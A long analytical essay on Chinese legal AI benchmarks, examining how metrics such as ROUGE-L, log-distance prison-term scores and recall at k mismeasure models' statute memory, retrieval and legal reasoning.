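The model misstates a rule that protects people who defend themselves as one that makes them criminally responsible, and this error lowers its score by less than one point in a hundred.

Another model might write 正当防卫造成损害的不构成犯罪, "causing harm in legitimate self-defence is not a crime", which is a fair short statement of the rule. It has 14 characters, and the longest sequence it shares with the article has seven, so it scores 2 × 7 / (72 + 14), or 0.16. (A program that compares words instead of characters will give slightly different figures.) A low score is reasonable if the task is to recite the article exactly. But LawBench also uses ROUGE-L to score legal advice, and the second model would be much more useful to a client.

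LexEval's results also give reason to doubt ROUGE-L. GPT-4 scored 16.0 on writing the analysis section of a judgment, while Baichuan-13B-base, a much smaller model not trained to follow instructions, scored 27.8. ROUGE-L cannot show whether GPT-4 wrote worse analyses or used fewer of the stock phrases that fill Chinese judgments. LawBench and LexEval both acknowledge that the metric does not fully capture the quality of an answer.

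The problem affects LAiW's main finding. Dai and colleagues report that models seemed able to handle complex legal work but did poorly on some basic tasks, which would be odd if the complex work builds on the basic tasks. However, LAiW scores all three top-level tasks by text overlap and most of the lower-level tasks by F1, and a score of 40 does not mean the same thing on both measures. LAiW also averages within each level before averaging the three levels, so each top-level task counts for one-ninth of the total and each second-level task for one-eighteenth.

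Dai and colleagues had legal experts check the top-level work. The experts found that fluent writing could cover gaps in legal logic on tasks that were lenient about it, but that responses on stricter tasks still differed markedly from the real results. These findings are better evidence than the overlap scores, and suggest that the models' apparent skill at complex work was partly skill at writing.

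### Prison terms

Because exact matching is too harsh for prison terms, LawBench uses what it calls a normalised log-distance. Fei and colleagues describe it in words, as the logarithm of the difference between the predicted and actual terms, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Write p for the predicted term and a for the actual one, both in months, and M for the longest term considered. Read literally, and with 1 for a perfect answer, the description gives

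score = 1 − ln(1 + |p − a|) / ln(1 + M)

With M at 180 months (15 years, the normal maximum for a single crime), GPT-4's score of 82.6% would then mean that its typical guess was within two months of the court's sentence. That is hard to believe. The builders more likely compared the logarithms of the two terms:

score = 1 − |ln(1 + p) − ln(1 + a)| / ln(1 + M)

On this version, the same 82.6% means a typical guess was off by a factor of about two and a half. If the court gave 40 months, the model might have predicted 16 or 100. So the prison-term scores, which are among the highest in LawBench, do not show that models were good at sentencing.

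Neither formula takes the law into account. Suppose the court gives the man with the phone 40 months for robbery, and two models predict 30 and 60 months. The second formula scores them 0.95 and 0.92. The 30-month prediction scores higher because it is closer to the court's sentence, but it is below the three-year minimum for robbery and would be lawful only if something in the case allowed the court to go under that minimum. The 60-month prediction is an ordinary lawful sentence. The first formula gives lower scores, 0.54 and 0.41, but the same order.

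LexEval has the model choose a range for the prison term instead. Its paper gives the first three ranges as 0–10, 10–25 and 25–80 years, but the unit is probably months, since no fixed prison term in China comes near 80 years. If so, four-year and six-year sentences fall in the same range and get equal credit, which seems fair for the phone case. Fines and payments need a separate numerical score.

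### The paired prison-term tasks

LawBench includes an early attempt to separate finding the law from applying it. In two of its tasks, the model predicts the prison term in criminal cases from CAIL2018, given the facts, the charge and a reference to the applicable article. In the first task the reference is only the article's number, while the second includes the article's full text. Fei and colleagues meant the second task to imitate a system that has already retrieved the right provision.

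If models were held back by not remembering what the article says, supplying the text should help them. In 2023 it mostly did not. These are the results without worked examples in the prompt, for the two best models in each of three groups (multilingual, Chinese and legal):

| Model | Article number only | With article text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.62 | 81.91 | −0.71 |
| ChatGPT | 78.75 | 76.84 | −1.91 |
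| Qwen-Chat (7B) | 76.74 | 77.19 | +0.45 |
| InternLM-Chat (7B) | 63.21 | 67.20 | +3.99 |
| Fuzi-Mingcha | 77.23 | 75.52 | −1.71 |
| ChatLaw-13B | 76.18 | 73.57 | −2.61 |

Most models scored high on both versions of the task but did no better with the article text, and Fei and colleagues conclude that most could not make effective use of it. Later accounts have sometimes overstated this finding; *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025), a review of legal benchmarks, for example, says that most models fail the task with the article text.

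The comparison is also weaker evidence about application than it looks. Even the "without" version gives the model the charge and the article number, so the model never has to find the law. Someone who remembers the sentencing range and is told that the case is a robbery under Article 263 would learn little more from the article itself. A model that can't use the text and a model that has already learned it could therefore both show no gain from having it.

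Prison terms are also a poor choice of outcome, because a model could apply Article 263 perfectly and still score no better than before. The article sets a sentence of three to ten years for basic robbery, but it doesn't help with choosing between 40 months and 60, and most of the remaining error probably lies in choices like that.

Cutting off long prompts may also have affected the results. Fei and colleagues put the article at the end of the prompt and kept only the first 2,048 tokens (the word pieces in which models read text). In the longest cases, this would have removed some or all of the article whose effect they were measuring. Most case descriptions are probably short enough to avoid this, but anyone repeating the experiment should put the article first.

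A better pair of tasks would ask for the charge twice, first from the facts alone and then with the relevant articles supplied. Improvement on the second version would show how many of the model's errors came from not finding or remembering the law. The remaining errors would mostly be failures to apply it. For prison terms, the tester could count how many predictions fall outside the lawful range, since the article's text sets that range.

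### Where reasoning models gained

Most of the models above answered straight away. Reasoning models, which developers began to release in late 2024, first write out a long chain of intermediate steps. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling LLMs for Legal Reasoning* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models of both kinds on 17 Chinese and English legal tasks. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, did best on Chinese law, and OpenAI's o1 roughly matched it on the English tasks.

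An earlier version of the study, by Yu, Gan and colleagues (2025), has detailed scores for nine models. The most useful comparison is between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, since the two share the same base model and differ mainly in R1's training to reason. On the mainland Chinese tasks, with scores in per cent:

| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step exam questions (LexEval) | 45.0 | 71.7 | +26.7 |
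| Judicial examination (JEC-QA) | 53.7 | 75.0 | +21.3 |
| Reciting articles (LawBench) | 36.1 | 55.9 | +19.9 |
| Judgments with several defendants (MultiLJP) | 62.0 | 67.2 | +5.2 |
| Identifying the disputed issues | 40.0 | 42.8 | +2.8 |
| Legal calculation (LexEval) | 88.0 | 90.5 | +2.5 |
| Judgments with one defendant (CAIL2018) | 77.0 | 78.0 | +1.0 |
| Matching a defence to a claim | 58.9 | 57.8 | −1.1 |

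R1 improved a lot on exam questions but hardly at all on predicting ordinary judgments. Most tasks have only 200 to 300 questions, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

The large gain on recitation is odd, because reciting an article takes no legal reasoning. Perhaps writing out intermediate steps helps a model retrieve what it has memorised, or perhaps R1's further training included more legal text. Not every reasoning model showed this gain. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 22.8% on recitation, below the 26.7% of GPT-4o, which answers directly. Yet o1-preview was the best of the nine models at naming the articles that apply in CAIL2018 cases, with an F1 of 96.7%. Published judgments pair facts with article numbers, so a model can learn which number goes with which kind of facts without knowing the article's wording. Finer-grained tests of statute memory, like the one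 by Xu and colleagues, measure knowledge of that wording directly.

On judgments with one defendant, the formula leaves little room for improvement. Yu and colleagues combine three results:

total = 0.3 × charge F1 + 0.3 × article F1 + 0.4 × prison-term accuracy

R1 scored 95.0% on charges, 95.7% on articles and 52.0% on prison terms, for an overall score of 78.0%. The paper lists this task among seven Chinese tasks on which even the strongest models score below 80%, and cites those scores as a sign that legal reasoning is underdeveloped. But nearly all of the marks R1 lost were on prison terms, where the answer key reflects one judge's choice within a wide range. In cases with several defendants, which are harder, R1's accuracy on prison terms fell to about 34%.

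Anyone reusing this scoring method should also check the weights. The formula weights each case by the base-2 logarithm of the number of defendants, which is zero when there is only one. Every case in CAIL2018 has one defendant, so the formula as written would give them all a weight of zero. The team must have used a plain average there.

The disputed-issues task shows another limit of answer matching. Models must choose from a numbered list of issues, and none reached 46%. In one appeal, the parties disagreed over whether a loan was a married couple's joint debt. R1 chose the label "determination of joint debt of husband and wife". The program marked this wrong because the key had a different label, for a claim about joint marital debt. R1 made no obvious legal mistake here, but many of its other errors were more serious. In two-thirds of the 30 wrong answers the team examined, R1 had missed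 the disputed issues completely.

Yu and colleagues also attribute some wrong prison terms to outdated law. In their example, R1 gave the basic range for running a gambling house as up to three years. The legislature raised that maximum to five years with effect from March 2021, so R1's answer is wrong under the current code. It would be correct for an offence committed in 2017, however, and all the cases in CAIL2018 predate the change. Researchers need to know the date of each offence before they can classify such an answer as outdated.

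The LexGenius results are less favourable to reasoning models. Liu and colleagues tested 12 models, most of them small, and found DeepSeek's R1 and V3 almost level, at 64.5% and 64.2%. Six legal professionals averaged 87.6%. Asking the models to think step by step made little difference to most of them, including R1 and V3. The gap between the professionals and the two DeepSeek models was widest in legal application, where the professionals scored 89.1%, V3 46.4% and R1 45.9%.

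R1 gained over 20 points on one set of exam questions and nothing on another, and the reason is unclear. The difference may come from the format. The multi-step questions from LexEval can have several correct options, so a model has to judge each one separately. Liu and colleagues rewrote such questions to have a single answer, which a model can sometimes reach by elimination. Contamination is another possible explanation, because JEC-QA has been public since 2019 and R1 may have learned more of it than V3 did. Running both models on the same new questions, once with a single correct option and once with several, would help separate the two explanations. All of these models are well behind the strongest of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

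## Testing memory of the statutes

LawBench's recitation task gives only the name of a law and an article number. Xu and colleagues consider this too loose for legal work because it leaves out the date, paragraph and item. Their test, CLAW (September 2025), is stricter. The recitation task in the *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026) covers 3,165 provisions, but its sample question still gives only a law and an article number.

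### The corpus and the two tasks

Xu and colleagues downloaded 453 documents from the legislature's online database and removed those that are not laws in the strict sense, such as State Council regulations. That left 306 national statutes in 424 dated versions. They split each version into articles, paragraphs and items, which produced 64,849 entries. Each entry is identified by its law, version date, and article, paragraph and item numbers. The corpus averages only about 1.4 versions per statute, so it probably lacks many older texts.

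The first task goes from text to number. The model sees a passage, the name of the law and the year of the version, and has to state where the passage stands. For the words about robbing with a gun, the answer would be Article 263, item 7. The second task goes from number to text. The model sees the address and has to recite the provision. (Xu and colleagues call these tasks "ID Retrieval" and "Content Retrieval", but the model has nothing to search.)

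The test covered ten general-purpose models from 2024 and early 2025. On the first task, Doubao-1.5-Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, did best, naming the right article 58.8% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 reached 56.1% and DeepSeek-R1 55.8%. Qwen-2.5-Max came fourth with only 24.1%, and every non-Chinese model scored lower. OpenAI's o1 came last, partly because it often declined to answer. Its score therefore combines poor memory with refusals, which a test builder should count separately.

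Paragraph accuracy averaged about a third of article accuracy. An answer counts at the paragraph level only if the article is also right, so models that found the right article also named the right paragraph about one time in three. Paragraphs are hard partly because they have no printed numbers. The answer format may also have lowered scores. The answer key leaves the paragraph field empty where it doesn't apply, which seems to include articles with a single paragraph, so a model that correctly answers "paragraph 1" for such an article may be marked wrong. Accepting both answers would avoid this problem in future uses of the test.

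Reciting a provision was a somewhat different skill from naming it. DeepSeek-R1 beat Doubao by almost five points at naming paragraphs, but Doubao reproduced the wording far better. Doubao's ROUGE-L score was still only 0.555, and its recitations needed about 48 single-character corrections on average. The paper equates this with one error in every eleven characters. That rate would be right only if the provisions averaged more than 500 characters, and most paragraphs and items in Chinese statutes are much shorter, so the true error rate is probably higher.

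### What the models got wrong

The team looked closely at DeepSeek-R1's mistakes in recitation. These are some of them:

| Error | Request | DeepSeek-R1's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extra text | Road Traffic Safety Law, Article 63 | All of Article 62, then Article 63 |
| Wrong paragraph | Administrative Litigation Law, Article 25, paragraph 3 | Paragraph 4 |
| Changed terms | Patent Law, Article 20, paragraph 1 | "Specific measures" instead of "procedures, time limits" |
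| Invented rule | Exit and Entry Administration Law, Article 48, on permanent residents | A rule for people stranded by natural disasters or equipment failure |
| Refusal | A tariff law dated April 2024 | No text, on the ground that its knowledge ended in July 2024 |

Another answer from R1 reproduced an article of the Criminal Procedure Law correctly, then added a garbled piece of a different article. Under the real provision, certain frozen assets go to the state treasury, but in R1's version they go to the court.

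A single similarity score ranks these errors badly. The Patent Law answer would score close to perfect, while the Road Traffic answer would lose many marks even though it contains the whole correct article. Reporting each kind of error separately is more useful. For example, a lawyer checking a citation with the right law and article but the wrong paragraph or item will still find the right article. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for false statements by legal agents, has a separate category for this error.

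### Guiding cases with the outcome supplied

The second part of CLAW uses the Supreme People's Court's guiding cases. Xu and colleagues dropped two that were no longer in effect and used GPT-4o to turn the disputed issue in each of the remaining 254 into a question. The tested models answered in free text, and a language model judged each answer by comparing it with the court's published reasoning.

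The judge used a rubric that describes good, normal and bad performance on five qualities: rigour of reasoning, accuracy of legal knowledge, logical structure, clarity and conciseness. It also gave an overall rating out of 100. To check the judge, three legal experts marked answers to 20 of the cases. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.96 among the experts themselves. The judge's result is encouraging, but 20 cases are too few to show how it performs across all the areas of law in the set.

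Gemini-2.5-Pro came first with 84.8, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 83.3. Doubao, the leader on article memory, scored 71.5 and came seventh of ten. These ratings come from Gemini-2.5-Pro itself, which was both judge and contestant. When DeepSeek-R1 judged instead, the order of the models stayed the same, and R1 rated Gemini slightly above itself, which counts against crude favouritism. (R1's grades for the five separate qualities are harder to trust. Many are round numbers such as 0.00 or 5.00, which would be very unlikely as averages over 254 cases.)

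The question also contains the court's decision. In the worked example, a company insured a cargo of palm oil against "all risks". The ship's owner got into a dispute with the firm that had chartered it, and the ship vanished with the cargo. The crew moved some of the oil to other ships for sale, and the Chinese authorities later confiscated the rest as smuggled goods. The prompt states that the Supreme People's Court made the insurer pay, and asks whether "all risks" covers a loss caused by such a dispute. The model can infer that the answer is yes, so it only has to explain why. Explaining a decision is a legal skill, but this test cannot show whether the model would have reached the decision by itself.

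### Does memory support reasoning?

Xu and colleagues found that models that recalled statutes better tended to get higher ratings on the guiding cases. The correlation was 0.61 for recall of articles, 0.70 for paragraphs and 0.68 for items. They conclude that knowing the provisions is necessary for legal reasoning but not sufficient.

With only ten models, these figures are very uncertain. The usual way to get a 95% interval for a correlation r among n models is to convert it to a quantity z, whose error is easier to estimate:

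z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = ½ ln(1.61 / 0.39) = 0.709

standard error = 1 / √(n − 3) = 1 / √7 = 0.378

The interval for z is 0.709 ± 1.96 × 0.378, or −0.032 to 1.450, which converts to a correlation between about −0.03 and 0.90. The data are compatible with anything from no relationship to a very strong one. The same calculation for paragraphs gives 0.13 to 0.92. The two intervals overlap almost entirely, so the higher figure for paragraphs is no real evidence that precise knowledge helps more. Both intervals are also too narrow, because the calculation assumes the models are independent, but DeepSeek-V3 and R1 share a base model.

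A real correlation could also come from general ability. A larger, better-trained model tends to remember more of everything and to argue better about everything. If ability is the only link between memory and case analysis, then in the simplest (linear) case

r(memory, analysis) = r(memory, ability) × r(analysis, ability)

If two test scores each had a correlation of 0.78 with ability, they would have a correlation of about 0.61 with each other (0.78 × 0.78), even with no other link between them. Training data could also make the scores correlate. Guiding cases are public and widely reprinted, so a model trained on a lot of Chinese legal text may have memorised both the statutes and the court's reasoning.

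The individual results support only half of the conclusion. Doubao's results show that good statute memory is not sufficient for good case analysis. But Gemini-2.5-Pro gave the best case analyses even though it named the right article less than a quarter of the time. Some knowledge of the law must be necessary, but evidently a model doesn't need to be able to match a passage to its article number.

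A larger study of German law separates memory from general ability somewhat better. In *GPBam*, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) had 32 models write full legal opinions on 81 exam-style cases in public law and, separately, recite provisions that the reference solutions often cite. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.92, and it was still 0.75 after the team controlled for a general index of model ability. Mistral-L, for instance, scores low on the general index but recites provisions best of the open-weight models in the study, and its opinions scored higher than those of many models with a higher index.

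This suggests that statute memory is correlated with something more specific than general ability, though the index is imperfect and may not fully remove the influence of general ability. However, when the team gave seven models the text of the provisions cited in the model solution, their essays improved by only 2 to 6 points out of 100. Without this help, the scores of all 32 models ranged from 4.8 to 76.4. If missing text were the weaker models' main problem, supplying it should have helped much more. A more likely explanation is that models trained on more German legal writing learn both the statutes' wording and how lawyers argue from them.

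### Which version governs

On 1 January 2021, the Civil Code replaced nine earlier statutes, including the Contract Law, the Property Law and the Succession Law. Much of the old content was kept but renumbered, while some rules changed.

Suppose a woman dies without a will, and her only surviving relatives are a brother and the daughter of a sister who died before her. Under Article 11 of the old Succession Law, only descendants of the woman's own children could inherit in place of an heir who had died first, so the brother would inherit everything. Article 1128 of the Civil Code extends this right to the children of a dead brother or sister, so the niece would get her mother's share. A court hearing the case in 2023 would apply the old rule if the woman died in 2019 and the new one if she died in 2022.

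The date of the first event does not always determine which law applies. The Supreme People's Court's transition rules apply the Code to some older facts, for example where the earlier law has a gap. The Code can also govern a contract signed in 2019 if the dispute is about performance after the Code took effect.

In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a test from 51,956 mainland civil judgments issued between 2022 and 2024. The courts applied the old statutes in half of the cases and the Civil Code in the other half. The model is given the facts and the plaintiff's claims and has to name the applicable law. The score is the number of laws that both the model and the court named, divided by the number that either named. The version must also match, so a model gets no credit for citing the Code's contract rules where the court applied the old Contract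 Law.

All nine models in the main experiment scored above 0.70 on the new-law cases and below 0.25 on the old-law cases. Yet their memory of the old statutes was quite good. When shown a provision and asked whether it came from the Civil Code or an earlier statute, they answered correctly 88% to 100% of the time. They also answered at least 80% of abstract questions about the transition rules correctly.

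A reminder to consider the timing of events helped many models a great deal. It raised Gemini-3.1-Pro's score on old-law cases from 0.13 to 0.50 at medium reasoning effort, without specifying which law to choose. The plain prompt requests the applicable provisions without mentioning dates, so some models may have treated the question as one about current law. A lawyer who did the same would still lose the case. Newer models score higher overall but still do worse on old-law cases. At its highest effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.32 on old-law cases and 0.72 on new-law ones.

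Few benchmarks would detect this. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a benchmark of Thai law published in November, includes an audit of 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. The answer keys of 44 cite statutes, at least in part, but only nine of those benchmarks record which version the key relies on. Six of the nine are Chinese, including CLAW. CAIL2018 records neither versions nor dates. One of the 53, the test by Huang and colleagues, grades a model on the version, so the audit's conclusion that none does is slightly too strong.

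In their Thai experiments, Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models the right sections for each case, first in the text in force when the court decided and then in today's text. Answers scored 0.45 points lower out of 10 with today's text when an amendment had changed the relevant rule, but no lower when it had changed only the wording. The F1 score for citations fell by only 0.04 on the rule-change cases, because the models still cited the right section numbers. A benchmark that checks article numbers but not the version of the statute would have missed nearly all of the loss in answer quality.

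A date alone can be ambiguous, so a prompt should specify which version of a statute is meant and when it took effect. Xu and colleagues label versions by the day the legislature adopted them, so in one prompt they ask for the Administrative Litigation Law "of 2017-06-27". That revision took effect four days later. A model that interprets the date as "the law in force on that day" would use the previous version, which lacks the fourth paragraph that the revision added to Article 25. Benchmark builders should also link the Civil Code to the statutes it replaced, because a list of the Code's versions will not include the Contract Law.

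### Testing memory when a system can search

Lawyers look things up, and so do most legal AI products. If a system will always have the statutes to hand, its ability to recite them may not matter much. The NitiBench+ leaderboard offers a direct comparison, again for Thai law but with models from late 2026. Each model answered 500 questions from memory, with a search tool, and with the correct sections supplied. These are some of the scores out of 10:

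| Model | From memory | With search | Sections supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 7.78 | 8.04 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.90 | 7.28 | 7.69 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.79 | 6.39 | 6.38 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 3.18 | 5.48 | 6.04 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.17 | 0.96 | 2.57 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has memorized little Thai law, but it does as well with a search tool as it does when given the relevant sections. A memory test alone would therefore badly underrate a product that uses the model with search. It would also miss that Qwen3-8B gains nothing from search because it never uses the tool.

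The case for testing memory is that search can fail without the user noticing. When Xu and colleagues switched on web search for DeepSeek-R1 and requested Article 82 of the Securities Law as of August 2014, the model found a page from 1998. It identified the date, inferred that the text was probably unchanged, and copied it. But a 2005 revision had moved that provision to Article 89 and made Article 82 a ban on trading securities with misappropriated public funds. A model that had memorized the law more accurately might have rejected the page. Memory also helps a model decide what to search for, and it is all a model has when it runs without internet access.

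None of these uses requires word-for-word recitation. To reject the 1998 page, R1 only had to recognise that the text belonged to an older version. The multiple-choice questions by Huang and colleagues test this recognition and are simple to score, although a model that guesses will get half of them right. A recitation test makes more sense for a system that has to quote statutes without looking them up, though designing a system that way is risky.

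Counting citations to provisions that do not exist is also useful when systems cite law from memory. In the Thai tests without search, all 6,157 sections that Claude Fable 5.1 cited existed, while 53% of those cited by Nemotron 3 Nano Omni did not. A program can check citations against a complete list of statutes without an answer key, but it will accept a real article that is irrelevant to the case.

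## Testing the search for applicable articles

A lawyer who has forgotten Article 269 can look it up, but only if they know what to look for. A statute-search test measures whether a system can find the relevant articles, without requiring it to answer the legal question. The tester gives the system a question and a large collection of articles, and the system returns a ranked list. A program then checks how many of the relevant articles are near the top.

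### Building the questions and the key

*STARD* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tests the search for applicable articles with 1,543 questions that members of the public asked on 12348, the Chinese government's legal advice site. Systems search 55,348 articles from laws, regulations and judicial interpretations.

Law students wrote the answer key. For each question, they narrowed down the area of law and translated the everyday facts into legal terms. For example, "What should I do if I am bitten by someone's pet?" became a question about a domestic animal causing damage to another person, which is how the Civil Code describes the problem. Finally, they kept only the articles needed to settle the question. Questions have 1.76 relevant articles on average, and 843 have only one.

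Two students worked on each question, and the team kept it only if both chose the same articles. The paper reports their agreement as a kappa of 0.53, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Under the team's rule, agreement on the final set should be perfect, so the figure may describe an earlier stage. If so, trained people often disagreed about which articles were relevant. A system gets no credit for returning a defensible article that isn't in the answer key, and leaving out disputed questions makes the test easier than the real task.

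An answer key takes less work to make if it comes from court judgments. In *JuDGE* (2025), a test of judgment writing, the search step has to find the articles the court cited, and every other article counts as irrelevant. A court that convicts the man with the phone under Articles 263 and 269 may not cite Article 264, and finding it would then count as an error. A lawyer would still want to read Article 264, because Article 269 requires an underlying crime such as theft.

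STARD contains only current law, which suits most people asking for advice but not a court case about events in 2010. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a smaller collection for questions about a specific time. The collection contains every version of 16 major Chinese statutes, with the dates when each article was in force. The paper's program removes versions not in force at the relevant time, then ranks the rest.

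### Everyday words and legal words

Suppose the thief's sister writes to the advice site: "My brother stole a phone in a shop. A guard stopped him, and he hit the man and ran. How long will he get?" Here is how her words might compare with those of Article 269 in Chinese:

| Her question | Article 269 |
|---|---|
| stole (偷) | theft (盗窃) |
| hit (打) | violence (暴力) |
| a guard stopped him (被保安拦住) and he ran (跑了) | resist arrest (抗拒抓捕) |
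| in a shop (在店里) | at the scene (当场) |

None of the important words in the question appear in Article 269. BM25, the standard keyword method, ranks articles by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. It may well rank a regulation on security-guard companies higher, because that regulation uses the word 保安 (security guard) throughout. Guessing that the crime is robbery (抢劫) wouldn't help either, because Article 269 doesn't contain that word and refers to Article 263, the robbery article, only by number.

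A dense retriever can do better because it converts each text into a list of numbers, placing texts with similar meanings close together. It can therefore connect "stole" with "theft" and find Article 264. Article 269 is harder to find because it is relevant only if the violence came after the theft and served the escape. Someone has to notice this before searching, which already requires a little legal reasoning.

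Training on the wrong kind of text can make a retriever worse than keyword search. Su and colleagues trained one retriever on STARD's questions and another on the facts that judges wrote in CAIL2018. The first found 60.6% of the relevant articles in its top ten results when tested on questions it had not seen. BM25, a keyword search method, found 39.4%, and the retriever trained on judges' writing found only 12.7%. The difference in wording between judges and the public probably explains only part of this, since CAIL2018 covers only criminal law and people also ask advice sites about pets and medical privacy.

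### Recall at k

These percentages are values of recall at k, the share of the relevant articles that appear in the first k results. If G is the set of relevant articles and Tₖ is the set of the first k results, then

recall@k = |G ∩ Tₖ| / |G|

The test's overall score is the average over all questions. Suppose Articles 263, 264 and 269 are relevant to the phone case, and a system ranks Article 264 first, Article 263 fourth and Article 269 twelfth.

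| k | Relevant articles found | Recall@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 264 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 263, 264 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 263, 264 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 263, 264, 269 | 1.00 |

If the system passes its first ten results to a language model, the model will receive the articles on theft and ordinary robbery but not the rule that connects them. Recall and F1 both weight every article equally, so a test builder should also report how often the governing authority appears in the first ten results.

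Two other common scores are even more lenient. The hit rate is 1 if any relevant article appears in the first k results. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant article. This search scores a perfect 1 on both, even though it ranks Article 269 twelfth.

Returning a fixed number of results also limits recall when a question has many relevant provisions. The model solutions in the German exam benchmark by Zubaer and colleagues cite 52 provisions on average, so a list of ten results could cover only about a fifth of them.

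### Rewriting the question

Later systems have done much better on STARD. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalMALR*, tested theirs on 309 STARD questions and on CSAID, their own set of 118 harder ones. The first two rows below come from the 2024 paper, which used all 1,543 STARD questions:

| System | Recall@10, STARD | Recall@10, CSAID |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.394 | not tested |
| Dense retriever trained on STARD | 0.606 | not tested |
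| Qwen3 retriever and reranker | 0.758 | 0.603 |
| The same, with further training on legal text | 0.769 | 0.632 |
| LegalMALR | 0.820 | 0.684 |

A reranker is a model that reads the first search results and puts them in a better order. The plain Qwen3 system had no special legal training, so much of the improvement since 2024 came from better general-purpose models.

LegalMALR adds a small language model that rewrites the question before searching. The model chooses a kind of rewrite, such as putting the question into legal terms, adding an unstated condition or splitting it into separate issues. The system searches with the new wording and adds the top ten articles to a pool. The model then chooses another rewrite or stops, after two searches on average. Finally, a larger model, Qwen-Max, ranks the roughly 14 articles in the pool and returns the top ten in order. The team trained the small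 model by rewarding it for finding relevant articles and penalising it slightly for each extra round.

A good rewrite of the sister's question would be "using violence at the scene of a theft to resist arrest". This is very close to the wording of Article 269, so even a keyword search would probably find the article.

CSAID has 60 questions from users of a commercial legal service, 30 that researchers wrote from well-known cases, and 28 from users' reports of failed searches. The real issue in one question is necessity, a defence for someone who causes harm to escape an immediate danger, although the question seems to be about wildlife protection or food safety. Each question has 7.16 relevant articles on average. LegalMALR found at least one for 117 of the 118 questions, but it missed an average of almost a third of each question's relevant articles.

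On STARD, the larger model used at the end, Qwen-Max, may account for most of LegalMALR's advantage. Given 60 candidates from a single ordinary search, Qwen-Max reached a recall at ten of 0.810, against 0.820 for the full system. That difference amounts to about three questions out of 309 and could easily be chance. Rewriting seems to have helped more on CSAID, where the figures were 0.633 and 0.684. But the comparison may not be exact. According to the paper, the ordinary search used Qwen3, yet the search's scores before Qwen-Max was added almost exactly match those the paper gives elsewhere for a different retriever.

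### Writing the article's label

*Generative Chinese Statute Retrieval* (Tu, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with no separate search index. A language model reads the question and writes the label of an article. Each label includes the branch of law, the type of provision, a short title and a summary. The team trained the model on the articles, ten machine-written questions for each article, and real questions from STARD. The program restricts the model to existing labels, so it can't invent an article.

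This avoids a weakness of ordinary search, in which a reranker can't recover an article that the first stage missed. But the model must learn the statutes in training, so it would probably need more training whenever the legislature amends them.

The paper reports a "Hits@10" of 0.544, compared with 0.337 for BM25 and 0.495 for a trained dense retriever. These figures are probably not hit rates. A hit rate can never be lower than recall on the same questions, and 0.337 is lower than BM25's recall at ten on STARD, which was 0.394. Several of the paper's baseline figures, including BM25's, match the reciprocal ranks that Su and colleagues published. If the column shows reciprocal rank, the comparable figures are 0.737 for LegalMALR and 0.674 for the plain Qwen3 system, although the test questions may differ. Those systems also use much larger models, so the gap is poor evidence of whether writing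 labels is a good method.

### Three runs of the same question

Better search matters to a user only if it leads to better answers. To find out whether it does, a tester can run the same model on the same questions under three conditions. The scores here are invented:

| What the model receives | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The question, with no articles | 40 |
| The question and the search results | 60 |
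| The question and the correct articles | 75 |

Search raises the score to 60, which is 20 points above what the model scores from memory. Perfect search would raise it to 75, so the tester attributes the 15-point gap to search errors. The model still loses the last 25 points when it has the correct articles, which suggests that it failed to apply them. LawBench's paired prison-term tasks were an early, partial version of this test, without a search condition.

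This split assumes that the correct articles contain all the law the model needs. In the phone case they don't, because the value that makes a theft "relatively large" is in a judicial interpretation. A model that gets this figure wrong lacks a piece of law, but its error would count among the 25 points. Mistakes in the answer key and the grading would too.

Supplying only the correct articles also gives the model a hint, just as LawBench's charge task does by naming the article. The third score may therefore be too high, which would make search look worse than it is and application look better. One remedy is to add similar but inapplicable articles, such as Article 267 on snatching, until the list is as long as the search results.

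The instructions have to stay the same as well. When Zubaer and colleagues added statutes to the prompt, they also changed the instructions, for example by warning that some of the material might be irrelevant, so the statutes may not account for the whole change in score. The tester should also count how many answers improved and how many got worse. With 100 questions marked right or wrong, a gain of 15 points could mean that 15 answers improved, or that 25 improved and 10 got worse.

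### Chinese results

*LexRAG* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2025) tested all three conditions on mainland Chinese law. The benchmark has 1,013 conversations, each with five consecutive questions from a client, and 17,228 articles to search. Legal experts wrote the reference answers and marked the relevant articles, about one per question.

Follow-up questions are hard to search with because they often depend on earlier turns in the conversation. "What documents are needed to register his household?" makes sense only to someone who knows who "his" refers to. Even after GPT-4o-mini had rewritten each question to stand alone, the best retriever reached a recall at ten of 33.3%.

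For the search condition, each model received the top five results. Another language model, Qwen-2.5-72B, graded the answers from 1 to 10:

| Model | No articles | Search results | Correct articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 7.24 | 7.09 | 7.37 |
| GLM-4 | 6.98 | 6.76 | 7.17 |
| GLM-4-Flash | 6.71 | 6.61 | 6.88 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 6.45 | 6.26 | 6.69 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.28 | 6.29 | 6.56 |
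| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.87 | 6.75 | 6.30 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.30 | 5.38 | 5.97 |

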